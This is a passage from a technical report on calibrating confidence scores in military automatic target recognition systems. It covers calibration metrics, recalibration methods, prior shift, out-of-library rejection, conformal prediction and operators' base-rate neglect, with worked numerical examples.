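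Richards and his co-authors also showed that ATR systems that seem alike may differ fundamentally in their ability to identify targets with high confidence. For example, two systems might both be right 80% of the time. One can only give its labels a confidence of 0.80. The other gives half of its labels 0.99 and half 0.61, and both figures are accurate. An operator who needs at least 95% certainty can use half the labels from the second system and none from the first.

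### Leap's proposal and the option not to declare

Leap considered the needs of both developers, who judge a system by its average performance over a whole test set, and users, who have to decide about individual labels. He proposed that the user's confidence in labels of a given type should, on average, roughly equal the developer's confidence in the system for that type. The developer's confidence is a rating that combines the system's accuracy, the number of test examples, and the average entropy of the posteriors, which measures how evenly they are spread over the types.

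A confidence function then converts the posterior of each label into the user's confidence. Leap points out that users of ordinary systems already apply such a function without noticing. If a system must label every object, every label in effect gets full confidence. If it withholds labels whose posterior falls below a cutoff, those labels get no confidence and the rest get full confidence. Leap wanted a function between these extremes and chose a quadratic curve that rises from zero.

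A simplified version with two vehicle types shows how the fitting works. Let p be the posterior probability of the more probable type, and let the user's confidence be k(2p − 1)². Suppose four labels have posteriors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With k = 1, the confidences are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.30. For the average to match a developer's confidence of 0.45, k has to be 1.5, and the four confidences become 0.06, 0.24, 0.54 and 0.96.

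The result is no longer a probability. Leap and Bauer (2008) state in *A confidence paradigm for classification systems* that confidence in their scheme is related to the posterior estimate but not equal to it. An operator who read 0.24 as a probability would think the label was probably wrong, but if the posteriors are accurate, such labels are right seven times out of ten. The scheme also makes the user's confidence depend on the developer's tests, and Leap observes that users often work in conditions quite different from the developers'.

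The proposal's handling of weak labels is more useful. An ATR system can wait for more evidence before declaring a type, and Leap treats the confidence function as the probability that it will declare. Under the fitted curve, the system would declare a label with a posterior of 0.7 in 24% of cases, chosen at random. Leap expected most users to dislike "rolling the dice", so he offered a fixed confidence threshold as an alternative. At a threshold of 0.5, the system declares only the labels with posteriors of 0.8 and 0.9. On average, 85% of those labels are right, compared with 75% of all four, but the system declares no type for about half the vehicles. Leap adds a second rating that weighs confidence against the rate of non-declaration and picks the threshold where the combined value is highest.

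Leap also distinguishes a non-declaration from an out-of-library report. After a non-declaration, another look may settle which library type the vehicle is. If the vehicle is out of library, further looks won't produce a correct type label, so the system should pass it to an analyst as an unknown. He allows for a third case, in which the evidence doesn't show whether the vehicle is in the library.

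### Checking the figures against outcomes

Users can check confidence scores, whatever method produced them, by counting how often the labels with a given score are right. A system is calibrated if, for every score, that share equals the score. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) gives an example from a neural network that sorts everyday photographs. The network gave one blurry picture a score of 0.94 for "plane", but only 80% of the pictures with such scores were planes.

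The usual method is to group labels with similar scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. Here are invented results for 200 labels:

| Average score in the bin | Labels | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the score. A perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. This one starts on the diagonal and falls below it as the scores rise, which means that its high scores are overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

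ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here N is the total number of labels and nₘ is the number in bin m. For the table, this gives 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.10. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also defines the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell targets from non-targets, so *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* (2005) uses two measures for ATR systems. The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination, and "confidence error" measures the accuracy of the scores. Halving every score would leave the ROC curve unchanged, because the objects would keep their order, but the scores would no longer match the outcomes. A system that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.80 has an expected calibration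 error (ECE) of zero, but its scores don't help in choosing which labels to check.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) also objects that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every score. At a score of 0.55, that gap means that 50% of labels are wrong instead of 45%, but at 0.95 it means that 10% are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many errors as an operator relying on the score would expect. The paper's alternative counts each wrong label as 1 divided by the error rate its score implied (1 minus the score), counts each correct label as 0, and averages over all labels. A calibrated system gets about 1. The system in the table gets (20/0.40 + 15/0.20 + 20/0.05)/200, or about 2.6, mostly from the 20 errors in the top bin. The extra weight on high-score errors suits target recognition, where people are most likely to act on high scores. However, a single error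 with a score very close to 1 can dominate the result, and a score of exactly 1 makes the measure undefined.

ECE also depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, as Vennos and colleagues point out, and recommendations on the number differ. No single measure has become the standard, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major ones. Sandia's survey, *Confidence Calibration Metrics* (Hagopian, Plackowski and colleagues), compares the strengths and weaknesses of various measures and tries some of them on eight substitute datasets. A developer who reports a low calibration error should therefore also name the measure and state how many labels are in each bin.

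### Correcting the scores

If scores are wrong in a consistent way, engineers can correct them without retraining the system. They need a set of images that were not used in training and for which they know what each vehicle is.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels in their new images most probable. A T above 1 makes the scores more even. With T = 2, the logits of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.2 become 1.0, 0.45 and 0.1, and the launcher's score drops from 0.67 to 0.50. Scaling doesn't change the order of the types, so the label stays the same.

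Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared temperature scaling with two other standard corrections on MSTAR radar images, using between 10% and 100% of the training images. Temperature scaling worked best throughout. The other methods, which adjust scores more flexibly, helped little and sometimes made calibration worse. One was so sensitive to its settings that, with 10% of the training images, changing a starting assumption reduced its ECE from 0.30 to 0.06. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, so there are fewer ways for it to go wrong when data are scarce, as they usually are for military vehicles. However, MSTAR images share backgrounds, which makes the test easier than field conditions.

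Linear log odds recalibration, the method of Vennos and colleagues, works on the scores themselves. One type, c, serves as the baseline. For every other type j, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio between its score xⱼ and the baseline's score, multiplies it by one number and adds another:

log(gⱼ / g_c) = log δⱼ + γⱼ log(xⱼ / x_c).

The corrected scores g must add up to 1. If there are only two types, and δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.94 (odds of about 16 to 1) becomes 0.80 (about 4 to 1). If every δ and γ equals 1, the scores don't change, so the method includes a statistical test of whether the original scores were calibrated, which ECE does not provide.

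The δ terms can also adjust the scores for prior probabilities, which temperature scaling cannot do. Suppose the softmax scores for the three vehicles are corrected with the lorry as the baseline and γ left at 1. δ is 1/90 for the launcher and 1/10 for the truck, the ratios of their numbers to the number of lorries on the civilian road. The launcher's corrected score is then 0.05, exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. No choice of T could produce this result, because temperature scaling would still rank the launcher first. This ability to adjust for priors is also a risk in recalibration, because engineers who fit the δ terms to images from a garrison build the garrison's priors into the scores.

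Vennos and colleagues criticize temperature scaling for requiring access to the logits inside the network. But it can use the logarithms of the softmax scores instead, because these differ from the logits only by a constant, which cancels out. This doesn't work if the system has already rounded the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. The method that Vennos and colleagues propose is more flexible, but it requires two numbers for every vehicle type except the baseline. For a library of ten vehicles, engineers must estimate 18 numbers, and they need enough images of each vehicle to do so.

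### Good on average, wrong for one type

Suppose a system gives 100 labels a score of 0.90, and 90 of them turn out to be right. The scores appear to be perfectly calibrated. But the labels divide by type as follows:

| Label | Number scored 0.90 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 80 | 78 | 0.98 |
| Missile launcher | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The score is too low for the T-72 and much too high for the launcher, but ECE pools all labels with the same score, so the errors cancel. An operator who sees "missile launcher, 0.90" should expect the label to be wrong four times in ten, rather than the one in ten the score implies. Temperature scaling would not help, because there is no average error to correct. Checking each type separately would reveal the problem, but rare types have few examples. With 12 correct labels out of 20, the true share of correct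 labels could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%, a range that excludes 0.90 but is too wide to show what the score should be.

Averages can hide differences between viewing conditions in the same way. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested programs that combine optical and radar images to map land cover, and plotted calibration separately for clear and cloudy areas. Several programs were consistently overconfident under cloud, where the optical image is of little use, while the paper's own method stayed close to zero calibration error. A developer could easily do the same check for vehicles, reporting calibration by vehicle type, viewing angle and terrain, as long as each group contains enough known vehicles.

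### How high is high enough?

A calibrated probability still doesn't settle whether to declare a target. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Declaring is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_FA. Not declaring has an expected cost of pC_miss. Declaring is better when

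(1 − p)C_FA < pC_miss, which is the same as p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.50. The same formula gave the threshold of 1 in 21 for a second look at the possible launcher, where a miss was 20 times as bad as an unnecessary look.

The probability p is a factual claim that tests can show to be wrong, but the 19 is a value judgment. Radar data cannot establish how many missed launchers are as bad as one attack on a civilian lorry, or whether danger to the commander's own soldiers should count for more than danger to the people on the road. Richards describes preferences of this kind in observing that military users will accept missed detections to avoid false alarms, while commercial users prefer the reverse. Leap's rating of confidence against non-declarations also describes such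 a preference. An engineer who ships a system with a default threshold of 0.95 has made the judgment for its users, perhaps without intending to.

With more than two types of object, the threshold also depends on what else the object might be. Suppose two detections each have a 0.90 probability of being a launcher, and the remaining 0.10 is for a military truck in the first case and a civilian lorry in the second. If the loss is 1 for missing a launcher, 1 for mistaking a truck for one, and 19 for mistaking a lorry for one, the expected loss from declaring a launcher is 0.1 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. The expected loss from not declaring is 0.9 in both. The right decision is to declare only the first, but an operator can't work that out from a display that shows only "launcher, 0.90".

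Deferring the decision to take a second look is another option, with its own penalty. Suppose the penalty is 19 for a false alarm, 1 for a miss, and 0.5 for a second look that always gives the right answer. The best policy is then to declare above a probability of about 0.97, dismiss the object below 0.50, and look again in between. A smaller penalty for the second look widens that middle range. If no second look is possible, the threshold for declaring returns to 0.95.

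All these thresholds assume the scores are calibrated. In the table of 200 labels, those with an average score of 0.95 were right only 80% of the time. For a label with a 0.80 probability of being right, the expected loss is 3.8 for declaring and 0.8 for not declaring. An operator who trusted the score and declared would therefore incur nearly five times the expected loss of holding back.

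## When does the figure stop being true?

Developers measure calibration on one collection of images, and the result holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the collection. A system whose scores were accurate on the test range can therefore give wrong scores in the field. The mix of vehicles may be different, some may be types the system was not trained on, or familiar vehicles may look different to the sensor. Engineers can correct for a new mix with a simple calculation if they know the new proportions, but there is no such formula for unfamiliar vehicles or changed conditions.

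### A different mix of vehicles

The correction follows from Bayes' rule written in odds. The odds that an object is a target equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the return is from a target than from anything else:

old odds = likelihood ratio × old prior odds

new odds = likelihood ratio × new prior odds.

If targets and non-targets each look the same to the sensor in both places, the likelihood ratio doesn't change. Dividing the new odds by the old odds removes it and leaves

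new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose engineers calibrated a system on test objects, half of which were targets, and it now gives a score of 0.90 to an object in an area where only 2% of objects are targets. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, based on prior odds of 1 to 1. In the new area the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the odds that the object is a target are 9 to 49, a probability of about 0.16.

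Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 test objects with this score, 90 were targets and 10 were not. The test set had one non-target for every target, but the new area has 49, so 90 targets with this score now come with 490 non-targets. An object with this score is therefore a target in 90 of 580 cases, or 16%. To be 90% sure of a target in the new area, an operator would need an original score of about 0.998.

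The ROC curve does not show this, because it leaves out how common targets are. Kerns therefore built a spreadsheet for comparing ATR systems that also calculates predictive values and tests how sensitive those values are to the priors (*Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, thesis, US Air Force Institute of Technology, 2007).

The correction gives the wrong posterior if "non-target" covers different vehicles in the two places. In the earlier example, the launcher's posterior was 0.48 near the garrison, where most other vehicles were military trucks, and 0.05 on the civilian road, where most were lorries. If engineers treat everything except launchers as one group and apply the formula to the garrison figure, they get 0.036 for the road. That is about a third too low, because a lorry is less likely than a military truck to produce the return. They can avoid the error by multiplying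 each vehicle type's posterior by its new prior, dividing by its old prior, and scaling the results to add up to 1. The launcher's posterior is then 0.05.

Kee, Rice and colleagues (2024) at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested whether knowing the mix of classes improves calibration in *The Bayesian Confidence (BACON) Estimator for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method estimates likelihoods from the last layers of a network and combines them by Bayes' rule with a weight for each class. The test set contained everyday photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 dogs, 333 cats and 667 images of each other class. Weights that matched these shares improved calibration on a measure that covers the scores of all classes, but made no significant difference to the ECE, which covers only the top-scoring class. Ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than their method on both networks they tried.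 However, the change in the mix was small, since dogs were only three times as common as cats, whereas the prior odds in the example above changed by a factor of 49.

Someone also has to find out what the new mix is. One method works backward from the share of objects that the system flags. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and π the unknown share of targets, the system flags a share q = πH + (1 − π)F of all objects, so

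π = (q − F) / (H − F).

With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system flags 11.4% of objects in an area with 2% targets, and the formula correctly estimates 2%. But 9.8 of those 11.4 percentage points are false alarms. If the local terrain raises the false-alarm rate to 11% and the engineers still assume 10%, they will estimate 3.4% targets. If the rate is actually 9%, they will estimate 0.6%. The same error hardly matters where half the objects are targets, because the estimate is off by less than one percentage point.

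Checking a random sample of objects by other means avoids this problem, but it takes many checks. A sample of 200 would contain about four targets. If it contained exactly four, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the corrected probability for a score of 0.90 could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.32. A missile unit may also move in or out while someone is checking the 200 vehicles.

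### Vehicles outside the library

A neural network that has to choose among known types can give a high score to a vehicle that resembles none of them, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 10, 7 and 6 for the launcher, truck and lorry give the launcher a score of 0.94. Much lower logits of −3, −6 and −7 give the same score. The 0.94 means only that the launcher scored far higher than the truck and the lorry, so the vehicle could still be something that is not on the list, such as a combine harvester.

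*Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) tested a radar classifier on types of objects it had never seen. The classifier assigned very high confidences, when ideally it would have spread its scores evenly or given a low score to the most similar type. Recalibration reduced these confidences significantly. A common remedy is to reject every label whose score falls below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that this relies on unknown objects getting low scores, and that some get high ones, especially those designed to fool the model.

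An older approach is to add confusers to the library. In *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005) started with a system that compared MSTAR images with models of targets and declared a target if the match was close enough. They added models of confusers, along with the likelihoods of the match scores for targets and for confusers. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the posterior fell from 0.27 to 0.09. The additions also helped against confusers that were not in the library, probably because an unfamiliar truck still looks more like a truck in the library than like a tank. Against these confusers, the system detected 65% of targets instead of 40% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When set to detect 90% of targets, it wrongly accepted 35% of these confusers instead of 50%.

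The gain is large, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare targets. If 2% of 5,000 objects were targets, the improved system would find 65 of the 100 and raise 490 false alarms, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

Nobody can model every vehicle, so more recent methods are designed to reject unknown objects without training examples of them. In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on the same known types. For each type, the system calculates how many standard deviations the second network's output is from that type's average, then multiplies the result by the first network's probability. If the highest product is below a threshold, the system labels the object unknown.

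The researchers used infrared images from the US Army covering 11 classes, mostly military vehicles, and left some classes out of training to serve as unknowns. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen known vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Known in training | Unknown | SCOUR | Three rival methods |
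|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed classes | Pickup, SUV, T-72, ZSU-23 | 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| Wheeled vehicles | Tracked vehicles | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Tracked vehicles | Wheeled vehicles | 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.67 |

SCOUR was the best method in every test, but its performance depended on the network and on which vehicles were missing from the library. A different network design raised accuracy on the seven known classes from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the area under the curve from 0.90 to 0.82, so a system that is better at naming vehicles in the library isn't necessarily better at rejecting others. The combined score can rank objects, but operators shouldn't read it as a probability because it can be negative or greater than 1.

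In radar images, too, the results depend on which types are treated as unknown. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR types. The highest softmax score separated those five fairly well from the other five. When they swapped the two groups, the separation largely disappeared, although the best threshold barely moved. They also tried OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class and judges each image by its distance from the typical features of the known types. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 over five choices of known types. Their own method, which compares features in pairs instead of one at a time, raised this to between 0.65 and 0.91. Developers who test rejection with one set of unknown vehicles therefore learn little about how well it will work with another.

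Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, build this concern into their experiment. They train their networks on ten target types and three types of confuser, without labels identifying the confusers. Other confusers appear only in the test. Training pushes the strength of a network's internal response toward zero for confusers and above a set minimum for targets. The system then averages this strength over 25 networks and rejects objects with a weak response. The researchers choose the cutoff that maximizes the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets rejected. A field user might need a different cutoff, because this rule doesn't account for how common confusers are or how serious each kind of mistake is.

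### Prediction sets

A system can report a set of types instead of one label with a score. The set should include the right type at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes the standard method, conformal prediction, which works with any classifier. Engineers take new images of known vehicles and, for each image, subtract the softmax score of the correct type from 1, so a large result means the network gave the correct type little support. They then find the value that about 90% of the results fall at or below. For a new object, the system subtracts each type's score from 1 and lists every type whose result is no higher than that value.

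If the value is 0.85, the set includes every type with a softmax score of at least 0.15. An object with scores of 0.67 for the launcher, 0.22 for the truck and 0.11 for the lorry gets the set "launcher or truck". If the launcher had scored 0.94, it would have been the only type in the set. A larger set means more doubt, and the set lists the types still in question, which helps when mistaking a lorry for a launcher is far worse than mistaking a truck for one.

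In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a clear photograph of a fire got the prediction set "fire", while a photograph of a traffic accident in unusual light got "fire" and "traffic collision". The paper recommends that experts examine images whose sets contain several labels. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio applied prediction sets to radar in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (2024). They used only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration, and their tests included unknown objects.

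The 90% is mathematically guaranteed only if the calibration images and the new images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no systematic difference. A change in the mix of vehicles breaks this condition. If the sets include the right type for 80% of launchers and 100% of lorries, coverage is 90% where the two are equally common and 80% where all the vehicles are launchers. For a vehicle outside the library, coverage is zero, because no set can contain its type. A set can still contain a single wrong name, which may look more authoritative to an operator than a single score would.

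Detection raises a further difficulty. In *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used a related method to choose a detector's settings so that, on average, it would miss no more than a chosen share of real objects. They tried limits of 30% to 50% for satellite images and 10% to 30% for drone images. In both kinds of image, some real objects had scores close to zero. To find them, a detector must also keep a great many false detections, which the researchers warn would frustrate analysts. They describe misses as generally the most serious error in intelligence work, the opposite of the preference Richards reports. The two views may differ because searching for a launcher and deciding whether to attack one are different jobs.

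### Familiar vehicles under new conditions

Changes in viewing angle, vehicle configuration or sensor alter the likelihoods, so updating the priors cannot correct the scores. Radar images are especially prone to this problem because they change so much with viewing angle. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Datcu, Huang et al., 2023) shows that a single bridge can look like several bridges.

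Shaya measured the effect of the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. He trained networks on the same number of images from ATRNet-STAR and tested them at angles missing from the training set. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy dropped to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the training images over more angles didn't help. In tests at a depression angle of 45 degrees, networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71%, and those trained at 15, 30 and 60 degrees scored 67%.

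A gap in the library can do more damage if it affects only some vehicles. In another experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training images at both the old angle and the new one, while the other ten had images only at the old angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognized the ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images at the new angle. It labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 better-covered types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Apparently the network had learned to associate the new angle with the types it had seen from there. It did fairly well on those 30 types, with 69% correct, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

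Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but he counted labels and did not measure scores. Accuracy was 96.8% on the kinds of ground used in training and far lower on new scenes, as described earlier, so the average score would have to fall from about 0.97 to 0.23 on new ground to stay calibrated. Blanking out the ground raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A larger network pretrained on some 180,000 radar images did no better. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst if its angle is far from that of the nearest stored image of any candidate type. This safeguard needs no confidence score, and the radar already records the angle.

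Vehicles of the same type can also differ in equipment, wear and damage, as the T-72 with fuel drums did in the SAIP tests. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), a network classified MSTAR vehicles with 90.5% accuracy if those individual vehicles had appeared in training and 84.1% if they had not. A better training method raised the figures to 96.2% and 89.8%, but the gap remained 6.4 percentage points. None of these tests involved camouflage or other deliberate concealment, which an opponent would choose because it changes the radar return.

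There is less evidence about what happens to the scores. In the 2021 radar study, calibration error grew as the researchers corrupted the images more severely, and recalibrated networks did better than the original one at every level. Recalibration in the laboratory therefore gives only partial protection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the calibration of large models for satellite images under five levels of artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, but it degrades only the optical channels, so it can't show how radar scores behave.

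When a system is trained on simulated images, its training data differ from real images even before it leaves the laboratory. Flynn's group trains on simulated radar images plus at most 250 measured ones. One check is to flag images that lie unusually far from the training images in a network's internal representation. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tried this with simulated and measured radar images. Four trained networks flagged from about 45% to 94% of the same 1,345 simulated images, even though they generally classified those images very well. An image can therefore be flagged as unusual and still be classified correctly. The flag is a reason to check the scores, but it doesn't give a corrected probability.

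### Monitoring calibration in use

Engineers cannot foresee every change, so they need a way to notice when scores are no longer calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used to detect small, persistent faults. A user needs only the scores and the true outcomes to run the chart, not access to the software's inner workings.

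A simplified version of the chart shows how it works. Suppose we want to detect whether labels with a score of 0.90 are now right only 70% of the time. Each checked label changes a running total by the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if 70% of labels are right divided by its probability if 90% are. A correct label adds log(0.70/0.90), or −0.25, and a wrong one adds log(0.30/0.10), or 1.10. The total never goes below zero. If the labels are still right 90% of the time, the average change is −0.12, so the total keeps returning to zero. If they are right only 70% of the time, it rises by 0.15 per label on average and passes a limit of 3 after about 20 labels. Unlike this version, the published chart recalculates its limits as it runs.

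The scores have to be calibrated before monitoring starts. Franck and his co-authors demonstrate this with a network that sorted 10,000 photographs into vehicles and animals. Its scores were so extreme that the fitted correction lowers a raw score of 0.99 to about 0.66. They then consider whether new kinds of vehicle in the field could cause trouble later.

The main difficulty for military users is finding out whether the labels were correct. If someone independently establishes the type of only one vehicle in 50, getting those 20 checked labels requires 1,000 labeled vehicles. Until then, engineers can monitor quantities that don't depend on knowing the true types, such as the share of objects flagged. But a sudden rise in that share may come from more targets, more confusers or different terrain, and each calls for a different response. Copley and colleagues planned, as future work, to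 monitor drift in satellite data and use it to trigger retraining.

### Accepted labels as evidence

Every validation produces an operator's decision, but these decisions can't replace the missing outcomes, because confirming a label doesn't establish that it is true. Of 1,000 objects with an original score of 0.90 in the area where only 2% of objects are targets, about 160 are targets. The analysts in the Haifa experiment confirmed 84% of the targets the system had marked and about 40% of the non-targets. At those rates, operators would confirm 134 targets and 336 other objects. Engineers who treated every confirmation as correct would conclude that 47% of the objects were targets, nearly three times the true share. The Haifa analysts worked with images in which 80% of the marked vehicles were targets, so they might have confirmed fewer non-targets in this area, but any false confirmations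 would still raise the estimate.

If the engineers then use the 470 confirmed images for training, 71% of the images labeled as targets will show something else. The retrained network will give such objects higher scores, and if operators are more likely to confirm images with high scores, more false labels will enter the next round of training. Priors estimated from these confirmations would also be too high. A test based on the same confirmations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system's output would match the operators' decisions more and more often.

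To break the cycle, engineers have to record accepted labels separately from verified ones and use only the verified ones to set priors or check calibration. The verified cases should also include a random sample of rejected and unflagged objects. Where nobody can inspect the vehicle on the ground, a second analyst can judge the image without seeing the label or the score. The system's answer then can't influence the second analyst, but both analysts may still make the same mistake if the image is misleading.

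## Do operators take base rates into account?

An operator who knows exactly how often a system errs can still misjudge a flag, because the chance that the flag is right also depends on how common targets are. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate this with an airport security officer. An alarm goes off for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags, and one bag in 100 contains a threat. An ATR system with the same error rates, examining 10,000 objects of which 1% are targets, would produce these results:

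| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not a target | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are correct. An operator who thought each flag was 95% certain to be correct would expect about 30 false flags, but there are 495.

Two mistakes lead to the answer of 95%. One is to confuse "the system flags 95% of targets" with "95% of flagged objects are targets". The other is base-rate neglect, in which the operator weighs the flag correctly but ignores how rare targets are. A flag is 19 times as likely from a target as from a non-target, which would make the probability of a target 95% if targets and non-targets were equally common.

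The two mistakes give different answers when the detector's miss and false-alarm rates differ. The example detector at the start of this report flagged 80% of targets and 10% of non-targets, and one object in ten was a target. An operator who mistook the hit rate for the probability that a flagged object is a target would answer 80%. One who neglected the base rate would answer 89%, which is 80/(80 + 10). The right answer is 47%. The mistakes also need different remedies, because stating the base rate won't help an operator who thinks the hit rate is already the answer.

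### The classic experiments

Much of the evidence on base-rate neglect goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one of their problems, 85% of the cabs in a city are blue and 15% are green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was green. Tests show that the witness names the right color 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 blue ones green. The chance that the cab was green is therefore 12/29, or 41%, but the most common answer is 80%.

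Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes another experiment, in which participants read short personality descriptions and judged the probability that each belonged to an engineer. They were told that each description had been picked at random from those of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group was told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. For any description, the odds of an engineer should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

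Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, explained such results by a mental shortcut they called representativeness. People judge how well a case resembles a category and use the resemblance as the probability, with little or no regard for how common the category is. Both naive and sophisticated participants did this, so training in statistics may not prevent it. An ATR display can encourage the same shortcut. A SAIP analyst saw the image of an object next to the templates it matched best. This helped the analyst judge whether the object looked like a launcher, but did not show how many lorries look like one.

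Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments*, gave a different explanation. She argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems, and set aside a base rate that seems coincidental when they have evidence that is more specific or suggests a cause. When she made the two kinds of information seem equally relevant, participants combined them. By that account, an operator might ignore the statement that 1% of vehicles in a district are missile launchers but use a report that a launcher unit left its garrison that morning, even though both are evidence about the prior.

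### Objections, and the opposite error

Critics dispute how general base-rate neglect is. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, re-examined the engineers-and-lawyers problem and argued that the result depends on whether people believe the description was drawn at random. When participants watched the random draw, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later found that people reason better with counts, such as "95 of 590 flags", than with percentages.

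Jonathan Koehler concluded in a 1996 review of the research that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that the amount depends on the task. He also objected to treating every departure from the textbook answer as a mistake. Real base rates, unlike those in textbook problems, are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. An operator with a two-year-old vehicle count for a whole province may sensibly give it little weight on one particular road.

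These objections limit what we can conclude about operators from the classic experiments, but they don't show that operators are safe from the error. People use base rates best when they have learned them through experience. An operator who found out the truth about several hundred flags would learn that about one in six was right and wouldn't need Bayes' rule, but in military use operators seldom find out whether a flag was right. They may also learn the wrong base rate in training if instructors put targets in half of the practice images to make good use of the time.

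Before the work on base-rate neglect, researchers mostly found that people revise their beliefs too little in response to evidence. In a typical 1960s experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards and others, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a second bag contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is therefore 97%, but people usually said 70% to 80%, a pattern Edwards called conservatism.

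In an early report for the US Navy, *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) proposed that analysts judge each piece of evidence and a computer combine the judgments by Bayes' rule. They saw indications that a computer did this better than the analysts. They also listed obstacles that ATR engineers still face, including how to choose the hypotheses, where to get the probabilities and what to do with evidence that isn't independent.

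The same person can show both base-rate neglect and conservatism. People tend to neglect the base rate when they have one striking piece of evidence, and to update too little when many modest pieces accumulate. An operator may meet both situations in one shift. On the civilian road described earlier, the probability of a launcher was 0.05 after one look and 0.57 after three. An operator might believe the first "launcher" label too readily and then respond too little to the next two looks. A warning that most flags are false would help with the first error but could make the second worse.

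### Which reliability figure should operators get?

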